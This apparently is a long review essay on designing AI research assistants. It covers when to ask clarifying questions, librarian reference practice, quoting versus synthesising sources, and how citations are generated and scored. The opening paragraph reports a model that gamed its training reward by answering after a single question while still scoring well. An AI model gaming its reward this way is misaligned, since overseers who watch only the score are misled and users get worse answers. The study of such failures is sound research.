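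A badly designed reward can also teach a model to stop asking questions too soon. In one training run in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model learned to answer after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its average reward was still 0.88, so anyone watching only the reward could have missed the problem. Repetition is another risk. Some users of Wu and colleagues' trained model complained that they had to give the same information twice. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a check for this during training. Before a question can earn credit, a second model tries to answer it from what the user has already provided.

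### Librarians playing a search bot

Simulated users don't get bored or annoyed, so studies with real people are a useful check. For *The Effects of System Initiative during Conversational Collaborative Search*, Avula, Choi and Arguello (2022) recruited 27 pairs of undergraduates who already knew each other. Each pair had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: choosing a volunteering programme in Africa, a holiday in South America and a dish for a dinner party. The students sat in separate rooms and talked over Slack, a messaging service. They couldn't search for themselves and had to send requests to a search bot called Max. One of three reference librarians played Max from another room, and the students knew this.

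Each pair worked under three sets of rules. In one, Max could only return a single search result for each request. In another, Max could ask clarifying questions before returning the result. In the last, Max could also make suggestions at any time, including when nobody had asked.

Students rated their effort about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale when Max could ask clarifying questions than when it could only return results, and Max sent about two fewer links per task. The questions also gave students ideas. One pair hadn't thought about fillings for their dish until Max asked. A few students objected to the delay, and one complained that Max spent much of the time "trying to understand the question instead of providing information." Ratings of satisfaction and of how well Max understood students' needs didn't differ clearly between the conditions.

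Unrequested suggestions had more mixed effects. Pairs considered more aspects of the choice, such as cooking time or how close together the sights were. But they found Max more disruptive and paid less attention to each other, and two people felt spied on. The study measured what people thought and how they worked, but not whether they chose a better holiday, so it can't show whether the extra considerations were worth the disruption.

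*Why and When* (Avula, Choi and Arguello, 2023), a second paper on the same sessions, reports what the librarians said when an interviewer took them back through every question and suggestion they had made. Many questions were about words that mean different things to different people, such as "safe", "easy" or "moderate" weather. Others were about purpose. When a student wanted trips to Rio in December, the librarian asked what the trip was for. The student replied "winter break", so the librarian followed up with a closed question, asking whether the trip was a vacation or had another purpose.

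Sometimes the librarian searched first and asked afterwards. One student wanted to know how safe Karongwe was. The librarian had assumed it was a city, learned from the search results that it was a game reserve, and asked whether "safe" meant crime or something else. In another session, the librarian searched for whether Uruguay or Chile had better nightlife in December, found little, and asked whether it had to be December.

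The librarians mostly asked questions right after a request, while the students were waiting for a result and paying attention to Max. They were more willing to interrupt when a pair had gone quiet, got stuck, or got a fact wrong that could affect their decision. Only three librarians were involved, and they gave these explanations afterwards, but their accounts suggest a sensible policy for software. It can ask as soon as the request arrives, or after a quick search has shown what is unclear, and otherwise leave people alone.

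### Whether an interview needs a person

Some librarians would object that this reduces the reference interview to collecting missing details. Nakashima and Irvin (2024), in *Confirming the Query Search Method*, describe reference work as an exchange between two people who trust each other, in which the person asking is also an expert on their own question. They write that it requires "an empathy of care", and that a machine lacks the "heart" to know a community. They are happy for librarians to use AI as a tool, but they worry that if AI makes the decisions during the conversation, the service will get faster and more people will be neglected.

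This argument is conceptual, backed by a decade of teaching, and makes at least two separable claims. The first is that the conversation is valuable in itself, which no measurement of search results could refute. The second is that people won't be able to express what they need unless a person draws it out. There is now some evidence against the second.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, built an AI interviewer to help people describe the social media feed they want. They cite the reference interview as a precedent. All 400 participants first wrote a description alone. Half then talked to the interviewer, which asked what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and which kinds of post they did and didn't want. The others got similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions alone. In the interview group, 48% preferred the feed built from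 the interview and 29% preferred the one built from their first attempt. In the other group, preferences split almost evenly. The AI's questions therefore drew out something that written guidance didn't.

The librarian-as-bot experiment also supports this conclusion. The work was easier when Max asked questions, and human presence can't explain the difference because students knew they were dealing with a person in all three conditions.

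Neither experiment involved anyone who was frightened, ashamed or in trouble. Little was at stake in either, since one concerned social media feeds and the other had students plan imaginary holidays. The objection remains strongest for the woman with a new diagnosis who asks for "information on breast cancer". She may need someone to notice that she isn't ready for survival statistics, and this evidence doesn't show that software can do that. The objection is also strong for questions that depend on local knowledge, such as which clinic has a sympathetic nurse. For ordinary research questions, the evidence favours letting software ask for clarification before it answers.

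### Which interview moves carry over

The librarian's practice of asking about purpose carries over well to AI assistants. Popowski's interviewer opened with such a question, and the librarians playing Max relied on them. The advice to keep these questions neutral presumably still applies, especially when the assistant may store the reply. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that habitually asks questions could collect personal details it doesn't need, and they recommend giving users a clear way to decline.

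Trial searches may work better for software than for librarians, because an assistant can run several in seconds. It can then draw the options for a closed question from the results. For example, an assistant that has found separate bodies of research on melatonin in adults and in children can ask which one the user wants, and the user needs no expertise to answer. But the assistant must ask before it settles on one interpretation of the request, because retrieved passages made the models in Su and Cardie's tests less likely to ask at all.

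Restating the request takes almost no time, and a deep research agent should do it before starting a long search. One sentence stating the population, the period and the kind of evidence would cover most of what the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study had left out, and the user could correct it before the agent searched the wrong topic for half an hour. For a quick factual question, the assistant can put the same sentence at the top of its answer and not wait for a reply.

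An AI assistant can easily copy the librarian's closing question, "Does that completely answer your question?", but may use it badly. The question helped librarians partly because they were there to keep searching if the answer was no. An assistant can also keep searching, but users soon ignore a stock question that follows every reply. A specific question, such as "This covers adults only. Do you need children as well?", gives them something to disagree with.

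Of the practices librarians use, offering unrequested suggestions transfers least well to AI assistants. Even trained librarians who could see the whole conversation annoyed people with such suggestions. An assistant has even less information, since a user who has gone quiet may be stuck or just reading.

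## Pointing to sources instead of asserting answers

Once a librarian knows what someone needs, she has to decide how much of the question to answer herself. The librarian gave the man with the turmeric question a review and suggested he ask a pharmacist, but she never told him whether turmeric works.

### What librarians may and may not say

The rule is firmest for medical questions. RUSA's *Health and Medical Reference Guidelines* (2015) say staff should never "interpret or make recommendations regarding" diagnoses, treatments, or particular doctors and hospitals. Staff should also explain this role to users and print a disclaimer on any health material they hand out.

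The rule for business questions is less strict. The American Library Association's *Guidelines for Business Information Responses*, last revised in 2022, describe the librarian as offering "research guidance but not specific business advice or recommendations". How much she interprets may depend on how well she knows the subject, so a business specialist may interpret more than a generalist. If a user can't follow a source, the librarian should look for another source that explains it or refer the user elsewhere, but the guidelines don't mention her explaining it herself.

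Individual libraries can be stricter. *Reference Service* (2000), a city public library's policy last revised in 2022, requires staff to always cite the source and quote it verbatim, "with no interpretation on the librarian's part". It singles out medical, financial, legal and tax questions. *Legal, Medical, and Business Reference Policy* (2004), from Rod Library at the University of Northern Iowa, allows staff to look up names and phone numbers but not to interpret sources or do the research for patrons. Patrons decide for themselves which information fits their situation.

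Librarians are still supposed to answer questions when they can. The first duty on RUSA's list for health questions is "to provide complete and accurate responses to users' questions when possible", and the business guidelines have almost the same wording. In the Maryland survey, librarians failed if they only handed over a source containing the answer.

Librarians may also evaluate sources. They can help people assess health information for bias and reliability, and advise on the relative merits of business sources. So the librarian may tell the man that a review of trials is better evidence than a supplement seller's page, and read him the review's conclusion, but she may not tell him whether his mother should take the capsules. Some cases are less clear. If the review reports a "modest" effect and he asks how much that is, explaining it would help him, but on a strict reading she would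 be interpreting a treatment.

### Which reasons apply to an AI assistant

RUSA states one reason, that library staff aren't healthcare professionals. This applies only partly to an AI assistant. A leading model can answer pharmacology questions far better than most librarians, though it has no more information than they do about this particular woman's health. A library can't test every staff member on every subject, so it makes sense to set the same limit for everyone in the job. But a developer can test a model on questions about warfarin and publish the results. Limited expertise is therefore a reason to restrict an assistant where it performs badly, but not to ban interpretation altogether.

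Liability is another reason. The health guidelines quote a statement from medical librarians that a librarian "cannot be held responsible for the scientific accuracy or currency" of everything in the collection. That is reasonable because other people wrote the collection. An AI company can't so easily say the same about a paragraph its own model wrote. It may well want to be cautious, but a disclaimer mainly protects the company, not the reader.

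Librarians also want people to be able to make their own decisions. The business guidelines recommend teaching people to use sources independently, but only if they are interested. The same condition seems right for an assistant. A student learning to review literature loses practice when a program does it for her, but someone checking a date loses almost nothing.

The remaining reason to point to sources is that people can check them. This matters more for an assistant than for a librarian, because an assistant can write claims that none of its sources contain. Better models do this less often, but readers still can't tell just by looking which paragraphs the sources support.

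### The dispute over answers and documents

*Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Google, argues that people with a question would like to ask an expert but often use a search engine instead. They then have to choose among ranked results and put the information together themselves. The paper gives the example of a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returned relevant pages, while a language model of the time returned a fluent paragraph with no indication of where it came from. The paper calls for a system that would set out the evidence on both sides and cite a source for each claim, as a good Wikipedia article does. The system should also draw on authoritative sources, avoid bias and use language the reader understands.

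They proposed to build this by training a single model on a whole collection, so that it would learn which document each piece of information came from and need no separate search index. Retrieval-grounded assistants have since been built for much the same purpose, but they keep the index.

Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, argued that people often work out what they want to know by searching. They imagine a tenant who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and some predatory organisations. A tenant who looks through a list of results can see this range of sources and start learning to tell them apart. A single paragraph with a link or two hides that range, even if the advice is good.

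In another of their examples, someone in the United States wants the phone number of a 24-hour advice nurse and doesn't know that the right number depends on her insurance. The web addresses in a list of results at least show which organisation runs each line. A written answer might give one number and leave out whose patients can call it. Shah and Bender also worried that answers sound final and tend to leave the question's assumptions unchallenged. In 2021, Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which around 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender accept that a direct answer suits simple look-ups, such as the height of Mount Fuji.

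Part of Shah and Bender's case was technical, and it has aged badly. They held that language models do no reasoning, and that a dialogue agent would need "science-fiction level advances" to replace a human specialist in the advice-nurse case. Today's assistants can ask which insurer the caller has, although the evidence in the previous section suggests that they usually won't unless trained or told to. Shah and Bender also saw no evidence that anybody had asked for a system like the one Metzler and colleagues described. People clearly want one now. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

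The argument about learning from the search doesn't depend on how good the technology is, because even a perfect paragraph would give the tenant someone else's understanding of the options. But how much that matters depends on the tenant, and one whose hearing is tomorrow may just want a phone number.

The best argument for giving answers is that some questions take many papers to settle. If forty trials disagree, a reader given a list has to read all forty, and perhaps none of them states what the trials show together. Librarians get around this by pointing to a review that combines the trials, which worked for the man with the turmeric question. But if nobody has written a review, or the latest one is ten years old, pointing to sources leaves most people without an answer.

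In *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025) compare search engines with four occupations. A Customer Servant returns exactly what the query asks for. A Librarian works out what the person meant to ask for and supplies it without judging. A Journalist adds balance and corrects falsehoods, and a Teacher decides what is true and worth knowing and may hide the rest. They think ordinary web search is mostly Librarian and expect search built on language models to move towards Teacher, because it gives one answer and leaves out most of the material it could have used.

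Their test case is the Covid pandemic, when someone might have searched for the claim that vaccination alters human DNA. They think the Teacher would be too heavy-handed, since most people wanted practical facts rather than an education in virology. They are more sympathetic to the Journalist, who would rank accurate pages higher, because false beliefs about a contagious disease can harm other people. They don't choose one model for every case. They acknowledge that their Librarian is more passive than a real one. A librarian following RUSA's health guidelines would help the user judge whether a page about the DNA claim was reliable, which is closer to the Journalist's approach.

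Lo (2025) argues in *The CARE approach for academic librarians* that librarians can no longer assume research starts with a search. Students often arrive having already read an AI explanation, which has shaped what seems plausible to them and what they think a complete answer looks like. He suggests that the librarian start with that explanation and take four steps: Classify, Assess, Review and Enhance. In his example, a student shows a librarian ChatGPT's account of peer review and asks whether it's right. The librarian asks whether it reads like a definition, an explanation or advice. They look for what is missing, such as differences between disciplines, and then check two or three claims against a handbook or an article. Finally, the student rewrites the answer in her own words.

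Lo's proposal is a sensible compromise, because the student gets her answer quickly and still ends up looking at sources. But Lo makes it in a commentary and reports no trial of the method. It also depends on the student showing the answer to a librarian, and a student who is satisfied with the answer has little reason to do that. The assistant therefore has to be designed to do more to direct everyone else to sources.

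### From a list of sources to a synthesis

Designers have options between a page of links and a finished essay. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared several of them by having 31 paid raters judge answers to 480 questions. The answers ranged from excerpts of web pages to free rewriting. Raters found answers more useful when they reworded their sources more, but the citations fully supported a smaller share of the sentences in those answers, and raters took longer to check them. The systems used GPT-4 and the 2024 Gemini, so the error rates are out of date, but the trade-off probably remains because it arises largely from the formats themselves.

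An assistant asserts the least when it gives a list of sources. The reader can see who published each item and form her own view of the range. In the 2024 comparison, lists of excerpts averaged 236 words and were rated least useful, because much of the text was irrelevant or in the wrong style for the question. The order of a list can also mislead, since people pay most attention to the top result and few go past the first page.

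Lists are also poor at correcting a mistaken question. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. The chatbots challenged false claims more often than the search engines did. The test was small and covered only one kind of falsehood, but the result is the opposite of what Shah and Bender feared. A system that writes sentences can tell users that their premise is wrong instead of leaving them to discover it from a list of pages.

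The next option is to show only verbatim quotations. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a research assistant of this kind for about 114,000 papers in computational linguistics. It works in three steps:

1. The program divides each paper into passages and searches them for ones that match the user's question.
2. A small model marks the words in each passage that help to answer the question.
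3. The program copies out those words and shows them to the user with nothing added.

Since no model writes any of the text, the assistant can't invent a finding, but it can still choose the wrong words to show. Recski and colleagues marked the useful words in 100 passages by hand and scored several models on how closely their selections matched, penalizing both missed words and wrongly included ones. The best model scored 53.6 out of 100, and the best general-purpose language model scored 48.7. The test covered only 20 queries, and the researchers also found the task hard. For one query, which came from a 1991 paper on parsing, the search didn't return that paper, and they had to study each passage it did return to decide whether it was relevant. In one passage of 4,700 characters, they judged only one sentence worth showing.

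An accurate quotation can also mislead when it is taken out of context. In the 2024 comparison, one answer about property rights in India quoted a web page as stating that the right to property is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The sentence came from an exam question that asked students which statements were correct, so the page hadn't asserted it. The raters found this kind of error in only 3 of 1,383 citations, but they weren't specialists and would probably have missed a subtler omission, such as quoting a sentence on a drug's benefits without the warning that followed it.

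*Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a further problem with very short quotations, which often leave out what the sentence is about. "It reduced pain" is no use to the man with the turmeric question if he can't see whether "it" was a capsule or a cream. Showing the surrounding paragraph fixes most of this but gives him more to read.

An assistant can also join quotations with a few words of its own. The result reads like an answer, and someone checking it only has to find each quotation and confirm that it isn't taken out of context. In the 2024 comparison, answers in this form averaged 57 words, 82% of them inside quotation marks, and raters could check them faster than any other kind of written answer. Paraphrasing the quotations increased checking time by over 40%.

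Quoting sources instead of asserting answers works only if the quotations are real. Nieman Lab reports on a BBC study from early 2025 in which journalists examined answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% either differed from the article or weren't in it. A model can get a quotation wrong when it generates the text itself, but a program can search the source for the exact words and reject any quotation it doesn't find. The words that link quotations need more care, because "however" and "as a result" are claims about how two sources relate, and possibly neither source supports them.

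Quotations can also fail to state the answer. One question in the 2024 comparison was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four accurate sentences, from which the reader could infer that one director was Argentine and the other British, but it didn't include a direct "no". Just over half of the low-rated quoted answers to questions like this had the same fault. A librarian who had to quote verbatim and interpret nothing would have had the same problem. Quotations also keep the vocabulary of their sources. A quoted explanation of the Episcopal Church that was supposed to suit an eight-year-old included the words "bicameral" and "synodical".

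A cited synthesis can state directly that the directors came from different countries. It can combine sources, draw the conclusion, and put it in words the reader knows. In the 2024 comparison, the syntheses that kept to their quoted evidence averaged 33 words, little more than half the length of the quoted answers. Of the four designs, only cited synthesis can summarize the combined findings of forty trials when nobody has written a review.

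It also gives the system the most opportunity to make mistakes. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by European public broadcasters, journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers that the same four assistants gave to news questions in 14 languages. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant issue, and a third had serious sourcing problems. The assistants have changed since then, and news differs from research literature, but the journalists found such problems in every language and with every assistant they tested.

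Readers have particular trouble noticing what a synthesis leaves out. *When Search Starts Answering*, Kong's opinion article from April 2026, discusses library search tools that now summarise articles as well as find them. Kong worries less about obvious errors than about answers that are "convincingly half-right". Even a reader who opens and checks every citation can't check a paper that the system never mentioned. Kong wants libraries to say plainly which part of the collection a tool searched and how it turned the question into a search. An assistant could state both in a sentence above its answer.

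Replacing bad sentences with quotations might make a synthesis safer. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives some idea of how much. A program checked 7,926 claims in AI-written text and flagged 3,014 as unsupported by their sources. The paper then compares three ways of handling the flagged claims.

| Treatment of the flagged claims | Flagged claims replaced | Share of all claims left in the text |
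|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0 | 62.0% |
| Substitute a sentence from the source, or delete | 766 | 71.6% |
| Rewrite, or else substitute a source sentence, or delete | 1,372 | 79.3% |

Quotation alone could replace only a quarter of the flagged claims. Allowing the model to rewrite raised this to nearly half, but the final check rejected 773 of its 1,686 rewrites. These figures measure how much text survived, and a text with fewer claims may still be better. Some of the substituted sentences also depended on surrounding sentences. For example, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison" makes sense only if an earlier sentence identifies her.

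Worledge and colleagues recommend choosing a design by what is at stake and by how much rewriting the reader needs. They favour excerpts or quotations for lawyers looking for case material and researchers looking for papers, who can read the sources and will draw their own conclusions. Free rewriting is fine for brainstorming, where mistakes matter little. The choice is harder when mistakes could have serious consequences and the reader can't use the original wording, as when a patient is trying to understand her medical records. They suggest a synthesis that adds nothing to its sources for such cases, but they didn't think any system available in 2024 was both useful enough and easy enough to check.

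An assistant can also combine the designs in one answer. For the turmeric question, it could state its conclusion in a sentence and, directly below, quote the review's sentence about pain and then a warning about warfarin, each with a link to the full paragraph. The man would have his answer and something short to take to Thursday's appointment, and the doctor could quickly tell the review's words from the assistant's.

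## How an assistant produces a citation and how citations are scored

An assistant takes many steps to produce the link under a sentence about turmeric, and most of them can go wrong without any visible sign. OpenScholar is a good system to follow because *OPENSCHOLAR* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes its whole design. The system's language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, are now old, but Asta's report writer and the DR Tulu agents both grew out of this work, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), an announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

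### One question through OpenScholar

Suppose someone asks whether turmeric taken by mouth relieves the pain of knee osteoarthritis as well as standard painkillers do.

OpenScholar first searches its own store of 45 million open-access papers, which runs up to October 2024. A program has split these papers into about 234 million passages of 250 words, added the paper's title to the start of each passage, and converted the result into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Splitting at a fixed length can separate a finding from its conditions. For example, the finding that pain fell by a third might be in one passage, while the fact that the patients were also taking ibuprofen is only in the passage before it.

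The program converts the question into numbers too and takes the 100 passages whose numbers are closest. A language model then turns the question into keywords for Semantic Scholar, which supplies up to ten papers per keyword, ranked by citation count. A web search limited to academic sites adds up to ten results, with only the abstract if the paper isn't open access. The three searches together return between a hundred and a thousand passages. They may miss the best trial, and expert raters complained that some of the papers OpenScholar cited were outdated or unrepresentative.

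Most of these passages are of little use. The first search compared the question with each passage as two separate lists of numbers, which is fast but crude. A second model, the reranker, reads the question and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. The program also gives some weight to citation counts, allows at most three passages from any paper, and keeps the top ten for a question that needs several papers. The writing model gets only those ten passages, about 2,500 words in total, from the literature for its first draft. The reranker learned what counts as relevant from another language model's ratings, so it may have picked up that model's mistakes.

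The writing model receives the question and the ten numbered passages, then drafts an answer with passage numbers after its claims. Because the program supplies the passages, the model can hardly invent a paper, but it can still overstate a result or cite passage 4 for a claim that came from passage 7. The small Llama model wrote better answers with ten passages than with five, but beyond ten both its answers and its citations got worse. A version that Asai and colleagues had trained for the task could handle up to twenty.

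The model then writes up to three comments on its own draft. A comment might be that the draft covers pain but not safety. In that case, the model also writes a new query and the program fetches more passages. The model revises the draft for each comment in turn. Revision sometimes makes the draft worse. When Asai and colleagues used this process to generate training examples, a model that compared first and final drafts rated the first better about 20% of the time, because the final draft was over-edited or repetitive.

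Finally, the model looks for claims that need a citation and don't have one, and adds a citation where a retrieved passage supports the claim. In this step the model is checking its own work, and it finds the citations after writing the claims.

### Counting good and bad citations

The two standard measures are citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of sentences needing support that their citations fully support. Precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

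Suppose a report has fifteen sentences, and five need no citation because they only introduce a topic or what comes next. Of the other ten, six have full support from nine citations in total, two have three citations that don't support them, and two have no citations. Recall is the share of sentences needing citations that have full support, here six out of ten, or 0.6. Precision is the share of citations that support their sentences, here nine out of twelve, or 0.75. Researchers often combine the two into a score called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.67.

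A company could describe this same report in several other ways, all of them accurate:

| What is counted | Share | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that lead to a real paper | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Citations that support their sentence (precision) | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Cited sentences with full support | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| All sentences, with those needing no citation counted as correct | 11 of 15 | 73% |
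| Sentences needing support that have it in full (recall) | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| All sentences with a citation that fully supports them | 6 of 15 | 40% |

A figure of "75% accuracy" could therefore leave out the sentences with no citation, which a reader can't check. Partial credit also changes the score. The reward formula used to train the agent in *DR Tulu* (2025) gives half a point for partial support and a full point to any claim that doesn't need a citation. If the two badly cited sentences were partly supported, this report's recall would be 0.8 under that formula instead of 0.6.

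Precision also has more than one definition. Asai and colleagues require a citation to support its sentence and be needed, so a redundant second source can count against the system. *DR Tulu* requires only that the cited text be relevant, so a trial of turmeric cream would probably pass as a citation for a sentence about turmeric capsules.

The averages also treat every citation as equally important. Wallat and colleagues give the example of someone asking how long Gabby was in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The answer was three months. The model attached three citations to the book's title, which the person already knew, and two to the word "novel", but none to "three months". These five harmless citations would raise the precision score even though the answer itself has no source.

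The scores can also be too strict. Asai and colleagues scored each sentence separately and found that when a sentence had no citation, a citation in an adjacent sentence often supported it. A human reader would usually understand that the citation covered both sentences.

Asai and colleagues removed OpenScholar's steps one at a time and tested each version on 100 computer science questions. With the small trained model, reranking mattered most for the citations. This step chooses which passages the model reads. Citation F1 fell from 47.9 out of 100 to 28.2 without the reranker and to 44.0 without the final citation check. Removing self-feedback, in which the model rereads its draft, raised F1 slightly to 50.2, though with GPT-4o as the writer the same change lowered it from 39.5 to 31.0.

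### What a deep research agent adds

OpenScholar searches once, perhaps with a few follow-ups. A deep research agent plans the report, searches many times, and often divides the work among several components, each a language model with its own instructions. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three open systems they tested, a planner writes an outline, searchers collect and condense web pages, researcher components turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator, which may never see the pages it cites, writes the report.

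To find out where citations go wrong, Hirsch and colleagues compared what each component wrote with what that component had received. An AI judge took one sentence at a time and looked for passages in the input that supported it. A faulty sentence could have one of four problems:

- Hallucination. The input doesn't support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance. The input supports it, but only in text that had no citation.
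- Uncited output. The component had a cited source and left the citation out.
- Insufficient citations. The sentence has some of the citations it needs but not all.

For each unsupported sentence in the final report, they first checked the component that wrote it. If that component had reproduced its input correctly, they checked the component that supplied the input, and so on until they found the error or reached the original web page.

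On 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model for every job. AI-Q's orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. Around 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations that it had dropped or never had, and the rest were claims that its input didn't support. In TrajectoryKit's reports, by contrast, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

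AI-Q's orchestrator nevertheless had one of the lower error rates among its components. It made mistakes in 31% of the sentences sampled, compared with 71% for the researcher components, whose notes often don't reach the report. The method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator, because it checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error. If a researcher component and the orchestrator both mishandled a claim, the method counts only the orchestrator's error.

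The components that read one document at a time did best. MS-Agent's searcher, which summarises a single page, made mistakes in 0.9% of cases, while AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 62% when it summarised all the pages from a search together. The systems and their models differ, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap, but the result is consistent with Acharya's doubts about summarising several papers at once.

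Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q, using 50 questions. One replaced the researcher components' notes with extracts from the pages they cited, which in effect let the writer see the sources. The other instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% with either repair, and precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and 91.0% with the instruction. The quality of the reports stayed the same. Each recall figure has a standard error of three or four points, so the gain in recall could be partly due to chance, but both changes are easy to make.

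A component can cite its sources correctly and still be working on the wrong thing. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined the whole process, from plans and searches to the finished text. They tested agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, xAI and Salesforce on 100 questions. Between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims had no support in the evidence they had retrieved. For another 7% to 21%, the cited document didn't support the claim but a different retrieved document did. These rates are high partly because Zhan and colleagues chose questions that two other agents had done badly on, so agents should do better on ordinary questions.

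The plans had problems that no citation check would catch. Salesforce's agent left 28% of the conditions in users' questions unaddressed, and OpenAI's left 4%. All the agents relied most on early results, even when later ones were more relevant. They were also more likely to ignore evidence that appeared in only a few passages than equally relevant evidence that appeared in many, so they could easily overlook a single trial that contradicts a dozen others.

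Agents rarely planned a step around an earlier false claim, doing so in at most 1.8% of steps. But when errors did lead to further errors in Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than half of the original errors came in the first third of the run. This supports checking early, and researchers have started to test whether software can do it. The TELBench test in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) divides an agent's log into steps and has models identify the steps with harmful errors. This is hard because failed searches and weak leads are a normal part of research.

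Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, separated two problems that a single score would combine. He ran a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a laptop and gave it 63 research questions, each based on a recent paper in machine learning or language technology. Each paper's own citations served as the reference list for its question. He varied how much text the model received from each source, from 400 to 1,500 characters, and whether the sources came from the reference list or from the model's own search.

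Showing the model more of each source raised the share of cited claims with support from 45% to 58% when it used papers it had found itself, and from 37% to 58% when it used the reference papers. Most of the improvement came from the first increase, from 400 to 800 characters. But when the model depended on its own search, it cited about 40% of the reference papers however much of each it could read, because the search returned fewer than half of them. Rewriting or deleting weak claims afterwards didn't solve this either.

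The 58% covers only claims with a citation, and 54% of the sentences in those reports had none. If each cited sentence is one claim, only about 27% of all the sentences had a citation that supported them, although some of the rest presumably didn't need one. Chaganti's result is also limited in range, because he showed the model at most roughly one OpenScholar passage per source. He notes that an earlier study found worse citations when models got full pages instead of selected extracts.

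### Whether the model used the source

A report could score 1.0 for both citation precision and recall even if the model relied on none of the cited sources. Some systems write an answer from memory and then search for something to cite. Others read documents, write an answer without citations, and add them afterwards. Wallat and colleagues point out that both kinds cite after the fact by design. If a model writes a claim and its citation together, as OpenScholar's does in its first draft, the citation may reflect what the model used, but this isn't guaranteed. OpenScholar also adds citations after the fact, in its final check.

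If a model relied on a source, changing the relevant facts in that source should change what the model writes, or at least where it gets the claim from. Adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change the citation. To test this second expectation, Wallat and colleagues copied a short phrase from Command R+'s answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another document and asked the question again. Khan and Bhuyan later adapted this pasted-words test.

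The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document came from an unrelated search, and in 57% when it was on topic but the model hadn't cited it before. So the model was doing more than matching words. It seems to have picked passages that looked relevant and also contained the phrase, roughly as a hurried student picks a reference for a sentence that is already written.

Wallat and colleagues based the 57% only on answers in which the copied phrase appeared again, about two thirds of the total. Khan and Bhuyan, who found much lower rates on a smaller model, counted every answer. When they used documents the model had already cited for another claim, it cited the altered document 79% to 90% of the time, but it cited the document 100% of the time when nothing had been pasted in.

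As the Berlin example showed, a citation can support a true claim even when the model answered from memory. Changing the evidence would show whether the model relied on it. Suppose a new review finds that turmeric doesn't help knees after all, and it replaces the old one in the store. An assistant that relies on its sources should change its answer, while one that answers from memory might keep the old answer and look for another passage to cite for it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead examines what happens inside the model as it generates a citation.

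### How AI judges score support

People can't check thousands of sentences against their sources every time a developer changes a system, so a model, called the judge, usually scores the citations. It first identifies which sentences need a citation. A program then fetches the cited text and gives it to the judge along with the sentence. Some judges are small models trained to estimate the probability that one text follows from another, and a sentence passes if the probability is above a threshold, often 0.5. Others are general language models given written instructions.

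The judge's instructions can be lenient. Under a prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way of training research agents, the judge should rate a statement as fully supported if "most information in the statement" comes from the source. A sentence that is right about turmeric and pain but gives the wrong dose could get full marks. The judge can also miss support that lies outside the text it receives. When Asai and colleagues scored models that cited from memory, they checked claims against each real paper's abstract, so a claim supported only in the results section would have failed.

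Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its labels with people's. Hirsch and colleagues had two graduate students label each of 50 sentences, and a third settled the disagreements. The judge's label matched the final one 76% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.62. The first two students' kappa with each other was 0.71, so the judge agreed with the final labels only a little less than the students agreed with each other. The judge was GPT-5 mini, which MS-Agent also uses to write its chapters. A model might score its own writing too generously, but this test couldn't have detected that because all 50 sentences came from AI-Q.

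Zhan and colleagues tested their judge on existing sets of labeled claims. It was right 95.2% of the time on general facts but only 87.3% on scientific ones, a difference that matters for a research assistant. They also had two people label 20 complete runs but used those labels to improve the judge, so its later agreement with the labels is weak evidence that it would do as well on new material.

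Chaganti varied the passing threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, and showing more of each source still helped. He then scored every cited claim again with a judge from another model family. The second judge also found an improvement, but his finding that the retrieved papers and the reference papers ended up equal was now only approximately true. Both judges were models, so they could still have been wrong in the same way.

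A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it wrongly passes more sentences than it wrongly fails. Suppose a judge passes 95% of the sentences that should pass and 20% of those that should fail. A system with a true recall of 60% would score 65%, and one with a true recall of 30% would score about 43%. The judge's mistakes raise the weaker system's score far more, which narrows the gap from 30 points to about 22. Anyone publishing a judge's accuracy should therefore report wrong passes and wrong failures separately.

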